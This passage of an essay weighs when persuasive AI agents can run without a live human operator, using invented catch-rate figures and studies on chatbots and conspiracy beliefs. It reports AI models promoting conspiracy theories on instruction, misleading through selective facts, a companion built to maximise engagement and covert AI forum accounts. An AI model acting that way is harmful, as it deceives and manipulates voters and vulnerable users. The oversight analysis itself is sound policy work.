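The table omits the EU's manipulation ban and the *Moffatt* decision because they concern what an agent does to people, whether or not an operator is watching. Neither requires a live operator, though one might help a deployer comply with the ban or show that it took reasonable care.

No rule in the table requires a live operator for a persuasive agent, and the only one that would have come close no longer exists. Some rules do require a way to stop the agent, but the Chinese ones mainly cover AI companions and the European one doesn't take effect for another year. European trading firms must already be able to cancel all their orders at once. An American campaign that texts people listed in the voter file can leave its agent unattended, and in many states it doesn't have to tell voters that they are talking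 to a machine.

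## When is it defensible to leave the agent unattended?

Most deployers are legally free to decide when to leave an agent unattended, so they need reasons that would satisfy the people their agents talk to. Researchers and companies have proposed several different answers, partly because they disagree about where the danger comes from.

### Positions for and against

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the most restrictive view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They examined 14 values, including safety, privacy and truthfulness, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people hand over control. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people recognised the false alarm only by comparing separate warning systems.

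Mitchell and colleagues argue against developing "fully autonomous" agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The agent MJ Rathbun probably came close. A text agent that looks up an answer and sends it is lower on their five-level scale, so their conclusion doesn't rule it out. But the scale only measures how much the software controls, so an agent can count as partly autonomous while it talks to thousands of people without human supervision. Their argument is a good reason to start with little autonomy and justify each addition. It doesn't show how much autonomy is too much, because they catalogue the risks without measuring them.

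Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a human overseer often makes things worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions. An overseer who can't catch the errors makes a faulty system look safe and then takes the blame when it fails. Green would keep an untrustworthy algorithm out of use even with an overseer. Before using any algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use one at all, give evidence that any human oversight works, and wait for the public to review and approve the case.

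This proposal is hard to transfer from governments to campaigns, because if a public body had to approve every party's agent, officials could block the opposition's. A campaign could still publish its justification and test results before launch so that journalists and rivals could criticize them. Green's argument does not support deployers who cite the poor record of overseers as a reason to have none, since Green also rejects simply dropping oversight.

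Shi and DiFranzo would prioritize human attention before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect someone other than the agent's user. Nearly every message from a persuasive agent affects someone else and can't be unsent, so a deployer has to use a message's subject to decide whether a person should review it. This requires knowing the risks of each subject in advance. Builders also rarely document where a person could step in. Shi and DiFranzo found clearly placed checkpoints in only 6 of their 63 sources.

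Companies that sell agents point to the people who would otherwise get no answer. That is a fair reason to let an unattended agent reply to a voter who writes at midnight, but a less convincing reason to let it argue with the voter for an hour. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), AI models argued people out of conspiracy theories, and a single tailored message achieved about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). A person could approve such a message before it is sent, as with the fixed texts in the *Science* experiments, if voters can wait a few minutes for the reply.

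Some persuasion would be wrong even under perfect supervision. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine someone who watches a political debate and then discusses it with a virtual romantic partner, which steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of the candidates. Each message could be polite and accurate, and an operator would see a product working as its owner intended. Burtell and Woodside consider prohibition, labelling, truthfulness requirements and legal remedies, and expect none of them to be fully effective. Banning all AI persuasion would be too broad, because some people want an AI to challenge their beliefs.

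### Is the persuasion acceptable at all?

A deployer should first ask whether the persuasion would be acceptable with an excellent operator supervising the agent. If it would still be wrong, hiring an operator doesn't help. The deployer should consider what problems removing the operator adds only if the persuasion would be acceptable with one.

Acceptable persuasion meets four conditions:

- **Consent.** The person chose the conversation, or can refuse it at no cost.
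- **Disclosure.** They know that they are talking to an AI, who deployed it and what it is trying to achieve.
- **Truth.** The agent's claims are true, and so is the overall impression they leave. The shopping agent that described unsponsored books flatly would fail.
- **No exploited vulnerability.** The agent doesn't get its results from someone's grief, loneliness or confusion.

Disclosing that an AI aims to persuade may make it only slightly less effective. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, the AI lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 9.1 points instead of 10.9. The difference could be chance, but the experiment could not reliably have detected a loss smaller than 6 or 7 points.

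Consent and disclosure make persuasion fair to the person, but informed people still can't protect themselves very well from an agent's errors, so someone else has to catch them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a Penn State experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong.

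### What does removing the operator add?

The expected harm from an agent is:

Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of conversations, p is the share that would be harmful if nobody intervened, c is the share of those that a person or system catches before the harm is done, and L is the average loss from each one that gets through.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of 30,000 conversations would be harmful, which makes 30. All the catch rates in this table are invented.

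| Arrangement | c | Harmful conversations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 30 |
| Live operator alone | 0.40 | 18 |
| Automatic safeguards alone | 0.50 | 15 |
| Both, with an operator who searches independently | 0.70 | 9 |
| Both, with an operator who mostly follows the software's alarms | 0.55 | 13.5 |

An independent operator catches 40 per cent of the 15 conversations that the software misses, so removing that operator harms six more people. An operator who mostly waits for alarms catches only 10 per cent of them, so removing that operator harms 1.5 more. Comparing the operator alone with the software alone would have suggested that the operator is worse than useless. The decision to remove an operator should depend instead on how many of the software's misses the operator catches, which a deployer can measure by planting errors that the software is known to overlook.

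At Taobao, software prompted 81 per cent of takeovers, which suggests that many real operators resemble the one in the last row. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the overseer, which is another reason not to assume a high c just because somebody is on duty.

Scope limits lower p instead. If they halved the number of harmful conversations, the software alone would let 7.5 through, fewer than the software and the better operator together let through without the limits. But with both the operator and the limits, only 4.5 would get through, so the deployer would still have to justify the three additional harmful conversations that get through without an operator.

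### When the average misleads

Multiplying the four numbers can give a small chance of a terrible loss the same expected harm as a large chance of a small one. Suppose a voter getting a wrong office address counts as a loss of 1 and a death as a loss of 1,000. These values are also invented, and nobody could defend the second to a bereaved family. With the software alone, 30 wrong addresses produce an expected harm of 15. If the agent contributed to a death in one conversation in a million, the expected harm would be 30,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5 × 1,000, which is also 15.

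Wrong addresses turn up in almost every campaign, and staff can find them and apologise. A death has about a 1.5 per cent chance in any one campaign, so most deployers would never see one and would conclude that their agents were safe. If a thousand deployers each ran one such campaign, about 15 people would die.

The result also depends on a value of p that nobody can measure. Even if a trial of 3,000 conversations produces no harm, the true rate could be almost 1 in 1,000, which would make the expected harm 15,000 instead of the deployer's estimate of 15. For losses like these, a deployer should set a limit on the worst outcome separately from the average, and keep the agent away from anything that could cause a loss above that limit.

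When a fault affects many conversations at once, the harm can grow faster than the number of voters misled. A 10 per cent chance of misleading 300 voters gives the same expected number misled as misleading 30 for certain, but 300 voters in one district could decide a close race, and that loss is much larger than 300 times the loss to one voter. The catch rate, c, also depends on how the fault is handled. For the overnight fault in the kill-switch example, the automatic stop gave a c of 84 per cent, while an operator who quietly corrects one conversation at a time might catch hardly any.

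Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, designed a mathematical model for clustered errors. It covers a single continuing project that passes back and forth between an autonomous AI and a person who works with AI help. In simplified form:

Current rate of incidents = normal rate + fading effects of past incidents

Each mistake makes another more likely for a while, and careful checking by a person weakens this effect. The best policy is for the person to take control after a cluster of mistakes, keep checking even once the work looks fine again, and hand control back as the danger fades. In logs of coding agents and task runs, Yan and colleagues found that knowing about past incidents improved predictions of later ones. They tested the policy only in a simulation, where, starting from AI control, it kept the person in charge 46 per cent of the time. This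 fell to 1 per cent when mistakes had half as much influence on later mistakes, and rose to 74 per cent when they had one and a half times as much.

Some of this applies to a long conversation, where the agent may build on its own false claim. The model doesn't describe a wrong closing time that reaches hundreds of voters through a shared file, because those errors have a common cause and don't cause one another. It also assumes that the supervisor learns of each mistake promptly, but a misled voter seldom gives any sign. The model doesn't include an emergency stop, and an unattended agent has nobody waiting to take over.

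The answer also depends heavily on the cost of supervision. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the share of time under human control fell from 76 to 14 per cent. It makes sense for a company risking its own project to cut supervision when it costs more, but a campaign can't use the cost of staff to excuse misleading a voter.

### A fact-correcting chatbot that people choose to use

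In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Of the model's claims that were checked, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

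The researchers later found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and *Science* issued a warning about the paper (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). They say that a reanalysis supports the original findings (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, and the fall in belief is still about 20 per cent. A separate research group has found a similar effect (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

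Facts seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. In *Just the Facts*, a model told to persuade without evidence lowered belief by only 3.8 points. A model told to inform people instead of persuading them did about as well as the original, and so did one whose replies were half as long. The deployer of such a chatbot can therefore tell it to make fewer claims and to inform rather than persuade, apparently with little loss of effect.

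Unfortunately, the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the AI either to promote the theory or to argue against it. The table shows the change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

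| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, the exception, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14 points. With GPT-4o, people found the AI that misled them more informative and less adversarial than the one that corrected them, so a deployer couldn't rely on complaints to reveal that an agent had switched from correcting people to misleading them.

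Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately reduced the share of false claims from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent in conversations where it promoted a theory. The model still moved people towards the theory, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

An honest deployer therefore has to worry about who can change the instructions and how a new model will respond to them. The instructions also have to let the chatbot agree with people who are right. An automated check rated about 2 per cent of the participants' theories as true, so a chatbot told to argue against everything would push those participants away from the truth.

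Breaking news is riskier still, because a chatbot may correct people with claims that later turn out to be wrong. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points compared with people who had discussed something unrelated. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution.

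Leaving this chatbot unattended is defensible on subjects where the evidence is settled, because people choose to use it and know what it is for, and its errors can often be corrected. In the experiments that spread conspiracy theories, a second conversation that exposed the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. The deployer should lock the instructions, retest after every model change and keep a way to contact users. Leaving the chatbot unattended would no longer be defensible if tests showed that it talked people out of true beliefs as easily as false ones.

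### A disclosed campaign text agent

Voters don't ask for campaign texts. But if the group sending them identifies itself in the first message and discloses that an AI will answer, a reply is a reasonable sign of consent to a conversation, though not to an endless one. Voters expect a campaign to favour its own candidate, so an agent that openly takes a side can acceptably be somewhat one-sided, as long as it makes no false claims about either candidate.

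At the invented rates above, a campaign with 10,000 conversations, roughly the size of the one in Wisconsin, would have 10 harmful ones. Automatic safeguards would let 5 through, and adding operators would reduce that to between 3 and 4.5. About a dozen people would spend the campaign watching conversations to protect one or two voters. Answering every question about how to vote with a link to the election office would probably protect more, because it removes the errors that make people lose their vote.

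With that link, an unattended agent is defensible for questions about the candidate's record and policies until the last few days. After that, the campaign has no time to correct errors, and a fault in the shared material could reach voters who are about to vote. During those days, someone with the power to stop the whole deployment should be on duty at all hours, even if they can't follow each conversation. A campaign that can't arrange this should switch the agent off and direct voters to its website.

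This verdict depends on operators catching few of the false claims that software misses. If a test with planted errors showed that operators caught most of the ones software missed, the campaign should pay for operators.

### An emotional companion

An AI companion is a persuasive agent if its deployer wants it to change what the user believes or does. The deployer might want the user to buy an upgrade, for example, or to get out of the house. These two aims need different answers on whether it is defensible to leave the companion unattended.

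A companion that uses a lonely person's attachment to sell things or win votes is not defensible, because it exploits a vulnerability. The way an operator measures success may be a warning sign. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that its makers designed to maximise the number of exchanges per session. It averaged 23, compared with 9 in text conversations between people. An operator with the same target would have no reason to have the agent end a conversation when the user needs sleep.

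A companion that encourages someone to sleep, call a friend or see a doctor can meet all four conditions. The industry's argument is also strongest here, because at 3 a.m. the user may have nobody else to talk to. But some users will be at risk of suicide, so the average loss is a poor measure of the danger. The danger can also build up over weeks, and here the reasoning of Yan and colleagues fits fairly well. After one alarming conversation, the deployer should watch that user more closely for a while, even if the next few messages seem cheerful.

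It isn't defensible to run an open-ended companion with no one available to take over in a crisis. Nobody needs to read every chat, and many users would hate it if somebody did. But the deployer should have trained staff on duty whenever the service is open, tell users beforehand that a person may join, and offer a helpline to those who refuse to let one join. A small company that can't afford this could restrict its product to approved exercises and replies.

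A large randomised trial could overturn this if it showed that users of an unattended companion came to no more serious harm than users of a staffed one. Because such harm is rare, the trial might need hundreds of thousands of participants.

### A covert agent on a forum

The AI accounts in the Reddit experiment were indefensible whatever they wrote, because users had not consented to the experiment or been told that the accounts were AI. There is therefore no need to apply the formula to them.

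Knowing how well covert agents work outside the lab is valuable because, as supporters of such experiments can argue, propagandists won't ask permission. But researchers can learn much of this from volunteers who agree beforehand that some of the people they meet may be AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants perceived it as human. Ballot and colleagues conclude that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI, not because of it. A deployer with good evidence therefore doesn't need a false identity to change people's minds, even if one might help a little.

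Covert agents also harm people who never talk to them. Burtell and Woodside point out that people tend to conform to what they think others believe, so a crowd of fake accounts can shift opinion by making an idea look popular. Checking individual messages would not detect this, because the false information is the apparent number of people who agree.

A covert agent on a public forum is indefensible with or without an operator. Only the members' informed agreement could change that, for instance if everyone had signed up knowing that some accounts were AI and were there to persuade them. The deployer would then, like any other deployer, have to consider what an operator would add.
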